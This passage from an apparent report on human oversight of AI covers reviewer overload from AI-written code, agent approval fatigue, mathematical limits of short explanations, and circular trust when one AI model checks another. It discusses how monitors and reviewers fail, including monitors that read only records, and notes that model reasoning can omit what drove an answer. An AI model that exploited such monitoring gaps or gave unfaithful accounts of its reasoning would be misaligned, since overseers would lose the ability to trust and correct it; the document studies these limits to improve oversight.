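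Lage and colleagues tested how well people cope with an explanation when they can work through it step by step. In six experiments, they told participants that a machine learning system had studied a group of aliens and worked out either which foods they liked or which medicines they needed. The researchers used aliens so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Each explanation was a short set of rules, written by the researchers, like "if it is raining and the alien is grumpy, serve dairy or vegetables". Participants used the rules to choose a suitable food or medicine, check one that the researchers suggested, or say whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer.

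The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed the results of 367. They excluded most of the others for failing practice questions. They varied the number of rules, the number of terms in each rule, how often a fact recurred, and how many new concepts the rules used. A concept was a combination of conditions, which the researchers either spelled out inside the rules or defined once on a separate line and then referred to by name. They measured how these changes affected the time people took to reach a correct answer.

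| Change to the explanation | Medicines | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| One more concept | 6.0 seconds slower | 5.9 seconds slower |
| Concepts named separately instead of spelled out | 13.0 seconds slower | 7.9 seconds slower |
| One more line | 1.2 seconds slower | 1.0 second slower |
| One more term in each rule's output | 2.4 seconds slower | 1.6 seconds slower |
| One more repetition of each condition | No significant effect | No significant effect |

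(The paper's text and its table of results disagree about whether an extra line had a statistically significant effect with the medicines or with the recipes, so the figures for lines are less secure than those for concepts.)

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Some explanations used five concepts, one more than the supposed limit, and participants needed all five to find the answer. They managed because they could work through the concepts one at a time, with the rules on the screen. Halford's academics could not do this as easily. The two studies are therefore quite consistent. Extra complexity slows people down when they can take a problem in steps and leads them to wrong answers when they cannot.

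This should not reassure the lender too much. The 367 people had already shown that they could do the task, and the researchers had told them to put accuracy first. There may also have been an effect on accuracy too small for the experiments to detect. Even if each concept always took only six seconds, 120 concepts would fill a twelve-minute review. The experiments never tested more than five concepts, and the hundredth is unlikely to be as easy as the third.

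The most surprising result is that naming concepts made the rules harder to use, since naming a group of conditions seems like a way to make a chunk. Lage and colleagues even call their concepts "cognitive chunks". They suggest that the extra definitions may have made the rules harder to scan. The names were also not yet chunks in the participants' heads, because participants had met each concept only seconds before and had to look up what it meant, whereas someone who knows the FBI doesn't have to look it up.

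Experts can get round the four-variable limit by treating several variables as one chunk, though this hides the detail inside it. An experienced loan officer probably thinks of "debt burden" as one thing, although it combines card balances, other loans and income, and so has room for three more chunks of that size. But this works for combinations that the expert has met many times. A model may rely on a combination of postcode, time of application and number of previous addresses that no lender has ever named, and thirty years of lending experience may then be of little use. This may be why experience with such data did not help Halford's academics, who knew how to read interactions but had no ready-made chunks for the ones they were shown.

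Teams and extra time help with some decisions but not others. If ten analysts divide up the inputs, someone still has to combine their findings, and if one finding matters only in light of four others, that person again has to relate five things at once. More time lets an officer take more steps, as it did for Lage's participants, but does not make any single step easier. An officer who cannot relate five things in twelve minutes may do no better in an hour unless they use the time to break the problem down.

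The third premise is therefore false as a general claim. It is closest to true when the intermediate steps mean nothing to the person checking them, or when there are more steps than anyone has time to check. Before the officer can follow the steps, someone also has to find the right five inputs and lay the steps out. With 2.5 billion groups to search, a program will probably do this. The officer can check each step but cannot tell whether the program chose the right ones.

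### Following a model and catching its mistakes

Lage and colleagues also found that participants had the most difficulty saying whether an answer would change if one fact changed. These questions took between 9 and 21 seconds longer than choosing an answer, and people got them wrong more often. This bears on the explanations that European courts may accept, because it would be a mistake to give an applicant the rules and expect her to work out what would have reversed her refusal. A letter that tells her, as the invented letter about card balances did, spares her that work.

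An overseer has to do more than follow the rules, though, because the rules may be wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* with 3,800 participants and models that predicted house prices. The models behaved identically, but they differed in whether they used few or many features of the property and whether participants could see how they arrived at their predictions.

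People who saw the inner workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its output, but no better at following it when they should have. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its sizeable mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tentatively attribute this to information overload. Someone tracing how the model got from floor area to price may have less attention left to judge whether the price is absurd.

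One way to test whether a loan officer understands a scoring model is to give the officer some files and ask what score the model will produce. An officer who had studied the model's workings would probably do well, but the house-price experiments suggest that the same officer could be worse at noticing when a score is wrong, which is the officer's actual job. The experiments do not prove that hiding the workings is safer, since an officer who sees only a score cannot find out why it looks odd. It might be better for the officer to form a rough view of the applicant before looking at the workings.

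These experiments are old by AI standards. They used handwritten rules and small statistical models, and participants judged one output at a time. Someone overseeing a language model today may have to read several pages of its reasoning or hundreds of lines of code. Human limits have presumably not changed since 2005, but people now have far more to check.

### Too many cases, or cases that are too complex

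Software companies provide some of the best recent evidence, because programmers have long reviewed each other's work and the records survive. A programmer usually submits a change to a program as a pull request, which a colleague reads and then approves, questions or rejects. AI tools now write much of this code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one software company from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of pull requests completed per engineer. Compared with early 2025, total pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

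The share of pull requests that any person reviewed then fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share approved without comment stayed at around 50%. Over the same period, the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, even as their silent approvals roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers may have read the code less closely as they had more to review, though some may have read it carefully and had nothing to say.

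This is mainly a problem of volume, and the four-variable limit does not explain it. The company had more changes than its reviewers could read, and would have had the same difficulty even if every change had been simple. More reviewers or fewer pull requests would have eased it.

The study also contains some hints about complexity. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to completion than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. The researchers acknowledge that the label may reflect complexity that size does not capture. That would be consistent with the delay, but the figure measures elapsed time, which includes hours when nobody was looking at the code. Size is also a poor guide to complexity. A change that renames something in 500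 places is long but easy to check, while a three-line change may be hard to check because it affects how four programs take turns using the same file.

It is also unclear how much harm the thinner review did. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones did not rise, which the researchers take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They add that such measures miss defects nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain.

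For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. They found that reviewers were under more strain both from understanding single large changes and from keeping up with many changes. Of those who answered, 60% said that they had to review a change that was too large more often since AI tools arrived, and 13% said less often. Keeping up with the number of reviews had become harder for 56% and easier for 22%. Reviewers also said whether they now reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to more often (47%) or less often (19%).

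One developer in the interviews described an AI tool's change that fixed the assigned problem but would have broken the way nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team realised this only after accepting the change. A reviewer could have found each line reasonable, because the fault lay in how the change affected something elsewhere. Another developer described the pressure of volume, complaining that colleagues in a rush "want an approval, they don't want a review".

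These are the impressions of people at one company, and only about 9% of those contacted answered. Still, their accounts agree with He and colleagues' records from a different company, which did not depend on anyone's memory. Many reviewers had turned to AI for help, and 79% of those asked about it used AI to understand the changes they were reviewing. People who used AI for review reported slightly more trouble keeping up, most likely because overloaded reviewers are the ones who look for help.

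In a small study by Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, the difficulty came almost entirely from volume. Psychologists and computer scientists checked how an AI system had graded students' answers. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every grade, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Some preferred to look for the kinds of answer that the system tended to grade too generously, or to concentrate on borderline cases. Participants also wanted to confer with other overseers. These methods don't require a larger working memory, and they would also suit an officer with 400 straightforward refusals to review.

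### Approving what an agent does

AI agents present their overseers with both problems at once. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents ask for permission so often that people develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. The volume of requests could cause this fatigue even if every request were trivial. But requests can also be complex, because the overseer has to judge each one against the agent's plan and earlier actions, which may not be on the screen.

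Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite research in which experienced developers coped by taking shortcuts. The developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This closely resembles what Halford feared in 2005, that overloaded workers would switch to a simpler version of the task. The shortcuts are often sensible, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or when no test covers the part that broke.

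Their position paper reports no experiment and collects remedies that mostly still need testing on agents. Some address fatigue, such as compulsory breaks and dividing long tasks into shifts. Others reduce interruptions. For instance, an agent could finish a logical unit of work and present it for review as a batch instead of asking about each action. The overseer could then see related actions side by side, which should help with complexity if the batch is small. But combining forty requests that nobody reads properly may produce a batch too large for anyone to understand, and Newman's respondents already complain about oversized changes. Shifts have a similar drawback, because the person who takes over at noon has to reconstruct what the agent did in the morning.

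The paper also suggests ways to detect that an overseer has stopped thinking. If someone takes no longer over a complicated set of actions than over a simple one, they are probably not examining either very closely. A company can also plant known errors and count how many the overseer catches, much as the lender might do with its old refusals. (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to rate their staff.)

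A lender could use planted errors to find out whether its officers miss mistakes because they lack time or because the files are too complicated. It would put the same kinds of mistake into simple and complicated files, and give officers some of each on quiet days and on busy ones. If they catch nearly everything on quiet days but miss many errors on busy ones, the lender needs more officers or fewer reviews. If they miss the errors in complicated files even on quiet days, new staff would probably miss them too, and the lender will have to change what it shows them.

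## Why a short explanation of a complex system leaves something out

The lender might replace its officers' screen of interacting inputs with a paragraph that sums up the model. Whether such a summary can be both short and exact is partly a mathematical question. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, approaches it through algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of something by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

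Rao treats an AI system as a function f that assigns an output to every possible input. An explanation is another function, g, that approximates f and that people can interpret, much like a simplified copy of the model. This definition is narrower than the usual meaning of "explanation". A refusal letter that cites a default in 2023 as the reason would not count, because nobody could use it to predict what the model would do with other applications.

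The Kolmogorov complexity of a function, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. (A bit is a single 0 or 1, and a typed character takes about eight.) This length depends on the programming language, but switching between two languages changes it by at most a fixed amount that is the same for every function. Rao sets a limit of k bits and counts a function as interpretable if a program within that limit computes it. The question is how small an error the best of these functions can achieve.

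A summary's error can mean its worst disagreement with the system on any possible input, or its average disagreement over the inputs that actually occur. Suppose a lender's model checks ten warning flags, each either set or not, and refuses anyone with three or more, except that an accident of training makes it approve one combination of five flags. The summary "three or more flags means refusal" has the largest possible worst-case error, because it is completely wrong about that combination. But if all 1,024 combinations are equally common, its average error is only 1 in 1,024.

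### The complexity gap theorem

Under Rao's complexity gap theorem, any explanation shorter than K(f), the length of the shortest program that computes f, must differ from f on at least one input. His version also allows for a small constant, which is unnecessary if the explanation and that program are written in the same language. The proof takes four steps.

1. Suppose that g has a program shorter than K(f), and that g agrees with f on every input.
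2. Then g and f are the same function, so the program for g also computes f.
3. But K(f) is by definition the length of the shortest program that computes f, so no shorter one can exist.
4. The supposition is therefore false, and g must disagree with f somewhere.

The result follows almost entirely from the definition of K. The proof doesn't show how many inputs g gets wrong, which ones they are, or whether the errors would matter to anyone.

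Very few of the possible decision rules for a complex system have a short, exact explanation. Ten yes-or-no inputs can combine in 2^10, or 1,024, ways. A decision rule assigns "approve" or "refuse" to each combination, so there are 2^1024 possible rules. If a short explanation is a program of up to 100 bits, there are just under 2^101 of them. Each program computes at most one rule, so together they cover fewer than one rule in 10^277.

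Tolerating some errors hardly helps. By Rao's method, if someone picks one of the 2^1024 rules at random, the chance that any 100-bit program matches it on three-quarters of the combinations is below one in 10^25. (He claims that a similar result holds for explanations almost as long as the full list of answers, which is too strong. A program that listed 80% of the answers would be wrong on at most 20% of the inputs.)

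### Real models are not random rules

A page can list a system's answer for every combination of inputs only when there are few inputs. One hundred bits is only about twelve typed characters, but a page of 3,000 characters holds about 24,000 bits, which is enough to print the answers for all 1,024 combinations in the example. With 200 yes-or-no inputs, the full list would have about 10^60 answers.

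The lender's model cannot be a typical rule of that size, though, because it fits on a computer. If the file takes up ten megabytes, K(f) is at most about 80 million bits, plus a little for the program that runs it. This is tiny compared with 10^60, so any model anyone has ever stored is exceptionally simple by this standard. The shortest program may be shorter than the file, but no general method for computing K exists, so there may be no way to find out how much shorter.

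Neural networks also seem to favour simple rules. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) describes an experiment on small networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and randomly chosen parameters. The most frequent rules were all simple, as measured by how much a standard method could compress their list of outputs, even though complex rules are exponentially more numerous. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reviews several studies that agree, and proves that the preference vanishes in an extreme, "chaotic" kind of network. Tiny networks with random parameters are weak evidence about trained models with billions of parameters, but they make it less likely that such models resemble random rules.

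A model can be simple in this sense and still be far too long for anyone to read. Eighty million bits would fill more than 3,000 pages. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* points out that a model's code and parameters are together a completely faithful explanation of it. For a small language model with seven billion parameters, each rounded to eight bits, that explanation is 56 billion bits long. Someone reading day and night, at about 4 billion bits a year, would need 14 years to finish it.

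*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* uses an inequality to show when a good model has to be complex. The gap theorem does not show this, because a complicated model may simply be bad. Apart from some small terms, the length of the shortest program that turns an input into the right output is at most the length of a completely faithful explanation plus a penalty for poor performance. The penalty grows as the AI gives the right output a lower probability. So if the shortest program is long and the AI performs well, the explanation must also be long.

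The theorem matters for systems that write essays or generate images, but it sets no useful limit for a system that only approves or refuses, because a program that prints "refuse" is always very short. It also covers only completely faithful explanations, and the paper leaves the limits on partly faithful ones to future work.

In practice, an explanation's errors may fall on inputs that never occur, such as an applicant who is nineteen and has held the same job for forty years. Rao has a hopeful result along these lines. Suppose that a model takes a thousand measurements, but that real cases vary in only about ten independent ways. The length of an explanation with a low average error then depends on the ten, not the thousand. (One of his lemmas implies that any explanation shorter than K(f) has some average error, but that cannot be true in general, since a mistake about something that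 never happens adds nothing to the average.)

Still, it is hard to know in advance what will never occur. Until researchers fooled CLIP with a label stuck on an apple, its developers might reasonably have left labelled fruit out of any summary of its behaviour. Even if a summary of the lender's model is right about 99% of refusals, a lender that refuses 400 applicants a day will give about four of them a false explanation, and the officer will not know which ones.

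### Explaining one decision

The officer is reviewing one refusal, so the explanation only has to be right about this applicant and people like her. This is never harder than explaining the whole system, because any explanation of the whole system also covers her case.

Rao estimates how much easier it is to explain a system's scores near one applicant than across all possible inputs. He considers systems in which a small change in an input can change the score only a little. To explain the whole system, he divides the possible inputs into a grid and records one score for each cell. With ten steps per input, two inputs need 100 cells and 200 inputs need 10^200. Near one applicant, a single score may be accurate enough. These figures exaggerate the difference, because the grid shows only that this many cells are enough, not that all of them are needed. For example, a model that adds up points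 for 200 inputs can be described exactly with a few hundred numbers.

He also claims that the explanation stays very short as the group of similar applicants widens, but his proof works only for very small groups. For larger groups, he divides the group into cells again and assumes that a short program can return the right score for each cell without storing the scores.

Explaining a decision by a single number has a more basic problem. "People almost exactly like you score about 540" is short and faithful, but it doesn't show the applicant why she scored 540. A useful explanation has to cover enough variation to show what would have changed her score, and the more variation it covers, the longer it may have to be.

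LIME, a popular method for explaining single predictions, makes this compromise explicit. According to *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), it picks the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g).

The first term measures how poorly g approximates f near the case x, with π_x defining what counts as "near". The second measures how complex g is. A version of g with three inputs may therefore score better than a more faithful version with twelve. Whoever configures the method decides how far "near" extends and how to measure complexity, but the officer sees only the three inputs that remain.

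Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) add in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that explanatory models of this kind tend to be less accurate near a system's decision boundary, where it switches from one answer to another. An applicant who missed the cut-off by eight points is therefore less likely to get an accurate explanation than someone who missed it by 200, even though she has more use for one because she has a better chance of overturning the refusal.

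### A short rule is not always an easy one

Now suppose, as an artificial test case, that the lender approves an application if an odd number of its ten flags is set. Mathematicians call this rule parity. Its program is very short because it only counts the set flags and checks whether the total is odd. Yet the decision always depends on all ten flags, and changing any one reverses it. The officer can follow the rule by going down the list and switching between "even" and "odd" at each flag that is set. This requires remembering only one word at a time, whereas considering all ten flags at once would far exceed the limit of about four variables.

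When a decision depends on the parity of ten flags, someone who knows nine of them can do no better than guess the outcome if the tenth is equally likely to be set or not. If the notice gave only the four "principal" flags, the applicant would therefore learn nothing about why she was refused, even though the complete rule fits in a sentence.

Some equally short rules are impractical for people to apply. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* illustrates the limits of human memory with the record for memorising the digits of pi, which is 70,000. A few lines of code can generate all of those digits. A lender could take each application's number, look up the digit of pi at that position, and approve the application if the digit is even. The program for this rule is very short, but no officer could check the result for application 48,211 by hand. K measures the length of the instructions,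 not the number of steps needed to carry them out. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* acknowledges this gap in its theorem and notes that modern AI models reuse their parameters many times.

Conversely, a rule with no short program may be easy to apply. If the lender had chosen its answer to each combination of ten flags by tossing a coin, it could print the answers in a table of 1,024 rows. The officer could find the applicant's row in a minute and confirm that the lender had followed its rule. The table would not give a reason for the refusal, because the lender had none.

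Afroogh and colleagues describe a "deep-superficial paradox" in which explanations that are faithful to a complex model overwhelm people, while those that people can follow misrepresent it. They also argue that a perfectly faithful and complete explanation would equal the original model, which would then no longer be a black box. This is true in a sense, but a model can have more than one faithful description. A table of the parity rule's 1,024 answers and the phrase "an odd number of flags" describe the same function equally faithfully, yet the phrase is much easier to understand. The paradox is unavoidable only for models that have no such phrase, and we can't tell whether one exists from a model's file size or number of parameters.

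### Does the law demand the impossible?

Rao argues from his mathematics that no regulatory framework can simultaneously pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can interpret, and negligible error in those explanations. If capabilities are unrestricted, a system's complexity K(f) may exceed k, the length of the longest program a person can understand. When it does, the gap theorem implies that any explanation a person can understand will be wrong somewhere.

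This argument equates capability with complexity. A chess program that followed every possible line of play to the end of the game would play perfectly and fit on a few pages, although no computer could finish running it. The lender's table of coin tosses is far more complex than parity, but no better at choosing borrowers. The argument also assumes that people can understand a program if and only if it is short, which parity and pi give reason to doubt.

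The main difficulty is Rao's claim that the error stops being "negligible" as the gap between K(f) and k widens. The result he relies on establishes only that the worst-case error is at least as large as the smallest possible difference between two outputs. If the outputs are "approve" and "refuse", the explanation must give the opposite decision for at least one possible applicant, who may never exist. If they are scores in whole points, the guaranteed error is a single point. The guaranteed error does not grow in either case as the system becomes more complex. So the claim holds if negligible error means no disagreement on any conceivable input, but Rao has not proved it for the average error over real applicants, which a regulator would be more likely to measure.

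European law does not require a short program that reproduces a system on every input. Rao reads Article 13 of the AI Act as requiring both interpretable output and accuracy, and suggests that the two are "potentially contradictory". But Article 13 is about whether the deployer can interpret and use an output, and Article 14 is about a system's relevant capacities and limitations.

The GDPR judgment comes closest to a contradiction because it calls for a concise account of what the company actually applied. If a refusal depended on twenty inputs that all affected one another, there might be no account that was both concise and complete. But the judgment concerns one person's data, and it lets a national court accept an explanation of how different data would have changed the result.

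The theorem would count against a law that demanded "full explainability" with no allowance for error, which is one of Rao's own examples. His analysis also supports the more careful claim that, for any system and any permitted error, an explanation has a minimum length, so a law that set both the error and a shorter length would be impossible to obey. How long an explanation may be is a policy choice. Rao also gives regulators good advice that does not depend on the theorem, which is to specify the purpose of each explanation, the inputs that matter for it and the error they will accept.

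Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, cites the gap theorem as evidence of a trade-off, then makes the much stronger claim that no set of readable rules can fully describe a large language model. Cheng argues that such rules would amount to an expert system, the kind of software that in the 1980s ran on if-then rules taken from specialists, and that expert systems are weaker than language models. But the history shows only that the rules people managed to write were weaker, not that every possible set would be. And even if a language model as a whole had no readable description, many of its valuable abilities might still have one.

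### Losing the race

Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, raises a similar concern without a theorem. Explanations cannot get much longer without overwhelming people, but models keep growing, so explanations have to leave out more and more detail. Sarkar concludes that explanation may never catch up with model complexity. Measuring complexity by counting parameters probably overstates the problem because, as he notes, a large network may contain a much smaller one that performs just as well.

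He thinks losing would be "less problematic than it seems", partly because people get by with very incomplete explanations of each other. Suppose an employee arrives late and says the bus was cancelled. The manager wants to know why the employee was late instead of on time, and that one fact is enough. A complete account of what went on in the employee's brain would not help.

Models can also be useful before anyone can explain them, and even when they are wrong. For centuries, astronomers predicted the movements of the planets accurately with a theory that put the Earth at the centre. Sarkar argues that most uses of AI will be mundane. Someone who automates the correction of spelling mistakes may not mind that the program misses technical terms, because they can fix those themselves. Explanations also require money and computing time, which may not be worth spending on a film recommendation.

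These examples are convincing, but in each one someone can notice errors. Astronomers could compare their predictions with the sky, and the person correcting a document can see the words the program missed. The manager knows how buses work and could find out whether this one ran. A lender has no such check on its refusals, and an officer has no everyday knowledge to fill the gaps when an explanation mentions an unfamiliar combination of inputs.

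People may not spot what an explanation omits. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI that explained its output reduced the accuracy of their diagnoses by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not help the clinicians recognise the bias.

Sarkar accepts that explanation is essential where errors have serious consequences. But he expects the same general-purpose models to serve both trivial and serious uses. He also expects customers to prefer a cheaper or better-performing model to a more explainable one. A lender may then end up using a model that was never designed to be explainable. One response he mentions is to build a second model that explains the first. The second model's explanations also have to be short enough to read. Checking what they leave out may mean comparing them with the first model's behaviour over thousands of cases, which an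 officer with twelve minutes cannot do.

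## When one AI system vouches for another: circular justification

An AI judge might be able to check explanations against thousands of cases, but the lender then needs a reason to trust the judge. That reason can be faulty in several ways, which people often confuse with one another.

The lender might trust the explanation model because the judge approves 97% of its paragraphs, and trust the judge because it approves the work of a model the lender already considers good. This reasoning is circular because the same 97% serves as evidence for both models. The figure could be just as high if both models overlooked the effect of an applicant's postcode.

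If the lender instead buys a second judge to check the first, it knows no more about the second than it did about the first, so it needs a third to check the second, and so on in a regress. Shark, in *AI auditing AI*, asks "who audits the auditor?" and answers that at some point people must remain involved. A person can end the regress only if they can tell a good judge from a bad one. That is a different job from reviewing a refusal in twelve minutes, and may well be easier, because the person can take weeks and use old cases.

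Shared errors are a separate problem. Suppose the lender tests its judge on 500 paragraphs written by its own staff, some with deliberate mistakes, and the judge does well. This test is not circular and does not require another judge. But the explanation model makes mistakes that the staff did not think of. It tends to cite a short credit history when the postcode was what hurt the application. The judge is a separate model, but it was trained on much the same text and accepts short credit histories as a reason, so it misses the error.

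If the lender's reasons for trusting the judge are circular or regress without end, they don't justify that trust, although the judge may still be excellent. When the judge shares errors with the system it checks, the checking itself is flawed, and this can happen even if the lender's reasons for trusting the judge look sound.

### Several copies of the same newspaper

A checker that is a copy of what it checks has all the same errors. Ludwig Wittgenstein described someone trying to confirm a remembered timetable by calling up a mental image of it. *Hauptli’s Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein’s Philosophical Investigations* quotes his objection that "justification consists in appealing to something independent", and the image is not independent of the memory. Wittgenstein compared this to buying several copies of the same newspaper to confirm a headline.

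Another copy can still show whether a smudge turned a 3 into an 8. Similarly, a language model's answers can vary between runs, so running the judge five times on one paragraph may expose a verdict that was a fluke. But if the judge wrongly accepts "short credit history" every time, repeated runs won't reveal the mistake.

Having a second AI system check the first may not help if both rely on the same record. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that if two cases leave exactly the same record, but something has gone wrong in only one of them, no monitor that reads only the record can be right about both. Adding more monitors that read the same record does not change this. Their example is a bibliography entry, which can have a plausible author, title, journal and year whether or not the paper exists, so someone has to search the literature to find out.

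The lender has the same problem with the 2023 default. A woman's file could read exactly the same whether she defaulted or someone with the same name did. Ten AI judges from ten companies would have no basis for telling the two cases apart, even if their training had nothing in common. To find out which is true, somebody has to ask the bank that reported the default.

The proof rules out a monitor that is right in every case, which is a high standard. If one in 500 defaults on applicants' records belongs to someone else with the same name, a judge that assumes every default is the applicant's own will be right about 99.8% of them, but it cannot tell which applicant is the exception.

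### A gauge that certifies itself

Philosophers have mostly studied circular grounds for trust in simpler settings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* recounts an example that Jonathan Vogel published in 2000. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has never checked it or looked in the tank. She sees that the gauge reads "F", concludes that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right on this occasion. She repeats this for weeks with different readings, then infers from her long list of matches between gauge and tank that the gauge is reliable.

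Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, describes someone who tests their own colour vision in this way. A helper holds up a card that looks red to the person, who concludes that it is red and that their colour vision has therefore worked. After enough cards, they have a perfect score. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and Cohen considers it absurd to think it could justify trusting one's colour vision, because nothing independent confirmed any of the judgements.

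A lender could easily, by accident, test the judge against the judge's own verdicts, which would make it appear right every time. No lender would do this openly, but an analyst might test the judge on a file of "verified" paragraphs without knowing that an earlier version of the same judge had verified them.

Titelbaum argues in *Tell Me You Love Me* that an investigation cannot support a conclusion it could not have undermined. Roxanne could have predicted before she started that every reading would "match". Titelbaum also imagines a king who has heard that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests, truthfully if he has had any, and otherwise with convincing inventions. The stories give the king no evidence for the rumor, even if they all happen to be true. The lender is in a similar position when it asks a language model for the reasons behind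 a score. The model will probably produce a convincing paragraph whether or not it has identified the real reasons, so the lender learns little from how convincing the paragraph is.

By this standard, agreement between the judge and the explanation model is weak evidence rather than none, because constant disagreement would have shown that at least one of them was often wrong. Cohen similarly concedes that a steady result with the coloured cards is worth a little, since if the colours had kept changing as the person looked, something would clearly have been wrong. But the test would have gone just as smoothly if red things always looked green to this person. Checking whether two models agree can likewise reveal erratic models, but it can't detect a mistake that both models make every time.

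Roxanne can avoid the circularity by checking her fuel gauge with a dipstick. Titelbaum observes that philosophers have written very little about what makes such a check "independent". For the lender, it is probably enough that the check would tend to give a different result if the judge were wrong.

### The same problem with eyesight

If circular support were always worthless, people would have trouble defending their trust in their own eyes. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, considers someone who believes that a goldfinch is outside the kitchen window. Another person could look too, or photograph the scene, but someone must eventually use their senses to look at the photograph or read any other instrument. A survey might find that 97% of a large sample of such beliefs were true, but the people conducting it would have relied on their senses throughout.

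William Alston called this epistemic circularity and distinguished it from logical circularity, in which the conclusion is one of the premises. The survey's list of goldfinches and trees does not include the premise that the senses are reliable, but the people who compiled it took that for granted in practice. Alston argued that the survey can still justify its conclusion.

1. An argument can justify its conclusion only for someone who is justified in believing its premises.
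2. Someone who seems to see a tree, and has no good reason to doubt it, is justified in believing that a tree is there. They do not first need a justified belief that eyesight is reliable.
3. The items on the list can therefore be justified before the conclusion is, and can lend it support.

The argument depends on the second step, which Alston defended by pointing to a regress. If seeing the tree is not enough without a justified belief that such experiences are reliable, it is hard to see why adding that belief should be enough. One could equally demand a further belief that the combination of the two is reliable, and then another. People have to stop somewhere, and Alston asked, "if at some point, why not at the outset?"

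He accepted that such an argument cannot persuade anyone who really doubts their senses, because that person will reject the list as well. It also cannot give complete assurance. Someone who insists on showing that every premise is justified will soon need the reliability of the senses as a premise, which makes the argument logically circular.

Other philosophers think that this is too lenient. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Richard Fumerton, who called attempts to justify perception by perception "blatant, indeed pathetic, circularity". Cohen argued in 2002 that knowledge becomes too easy if a source can provide it before anyone knows that the source is reliable. But the stricter rule, that you must establish a source's reliability before relying on it, seems to make knowledge impossible, since you have to rely on something to establish anything. Titelbaum reports James Van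 Cleve's argument that any theory that rules out bootstrapping will be open to scepticism. The Internet Encyclopedia concludes that nobody has a completely satisfactory solution.

Even if Alston's argument is right, the lender cannot apply it to the judge, because it concerns only what he calls basic sources, whose reliability nobody can support without using them. Eyesight may belong to a basic source, but an AI judge does not, because the lender can check its verdicts by other means. For example, the lender can look up bankruptcies in a public register, or change an applicant's postcode, rerun the scoring model and see whether the score moves. The lender can therefore avoid the circularity of using the judge to validate itself.

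The second step also applies only where there is no good reason for doubt. There is good reason to doubt language models here, because researchers have found cases where their written reasoning omits what actually influenced the answer. Once someone has a reason to distrust a source, more output from that source cannot restore their confidence. Alston later conceded, in a passage the encyclopedia quotes, that a crystal-ball gazer could also say that the ball's record would prove it reliable if it were reliable. That statement is true of every source, reliable or not, so it cannot help people decide whether to trust one.

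His point about the regress is more useful to the lender. The lender can stop validating validators when it reaches a check it has ordinary reasons to trust, such as a clerk reading the bankruptcy register, even though that check depends on the clerk's eyesight.

### Agents that license their own claims

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that the standard design of AI agents includes circular justification. An agent typically works by calling tools. One tool may query a database, another may sort a list, and a third may be a second language model acting as an expert. The surrounding software adds each tool's reply to the material the agent reasons from. Romanchuk and Bondar make three assumptions about this software.

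1. The agent's statements and the tools' replies belong to one type, and the software treats them as interchangeable.
2. The software accepts every tool's reply as an observation, regardless of what kind of tool produced it.
3. The software gives each claim a status, which determines whether the agent may assert it outright, assert it with conditions, or not assert it. Text from a language model may influence that status.

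Suppose the lender's agent tentatively rates an applicant as high risk. It queries its "risk expert", a second language model, which also rates the risk as high. Under the second assumption, this second rating counts as an observation, and under the third, the software may use it to promote the agent's tentative rating to an assertion. Yet neither model has used any new fact about the applicant. Romanchuk and Bondar call such an unjustified promotion "semantic laundering" and conclude that circular justification is inevitable in systems of this design.

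In one medical example, a language model suggests pneumonia and recommends amoxicillin, with a confidence of 0.65. Once the software files this as an observation, the 0.65 is lost and the agent may state it categorically.

The first two assumptions describe a real way of building agents, which engineers might choose because a single format for all replies is simple. Romanchuk and Bondar say that it is the dominant pattern, but they support this with well-known frameworks and their own code rather than a survey of systems in use. The second assumption causes most of the problem, and engineers can drop it. Romanchuk and Bondar suggest labelling each tool as an observer (a sensor or a database), a computation (sorting or filtering observations) or a generator (a language model), and never counting a generator's output as an observation. As they acknowledge, their conclusion therefore applies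 only to agents that fit the assumptions.

The third assumption is too weak to show that circular justification is "inevitable". If a language model's text *may* influence the status of a claim, then circular justification may occur. For example, an agent whose only tool was a database could satisfy all three assumptions and never consult another model.

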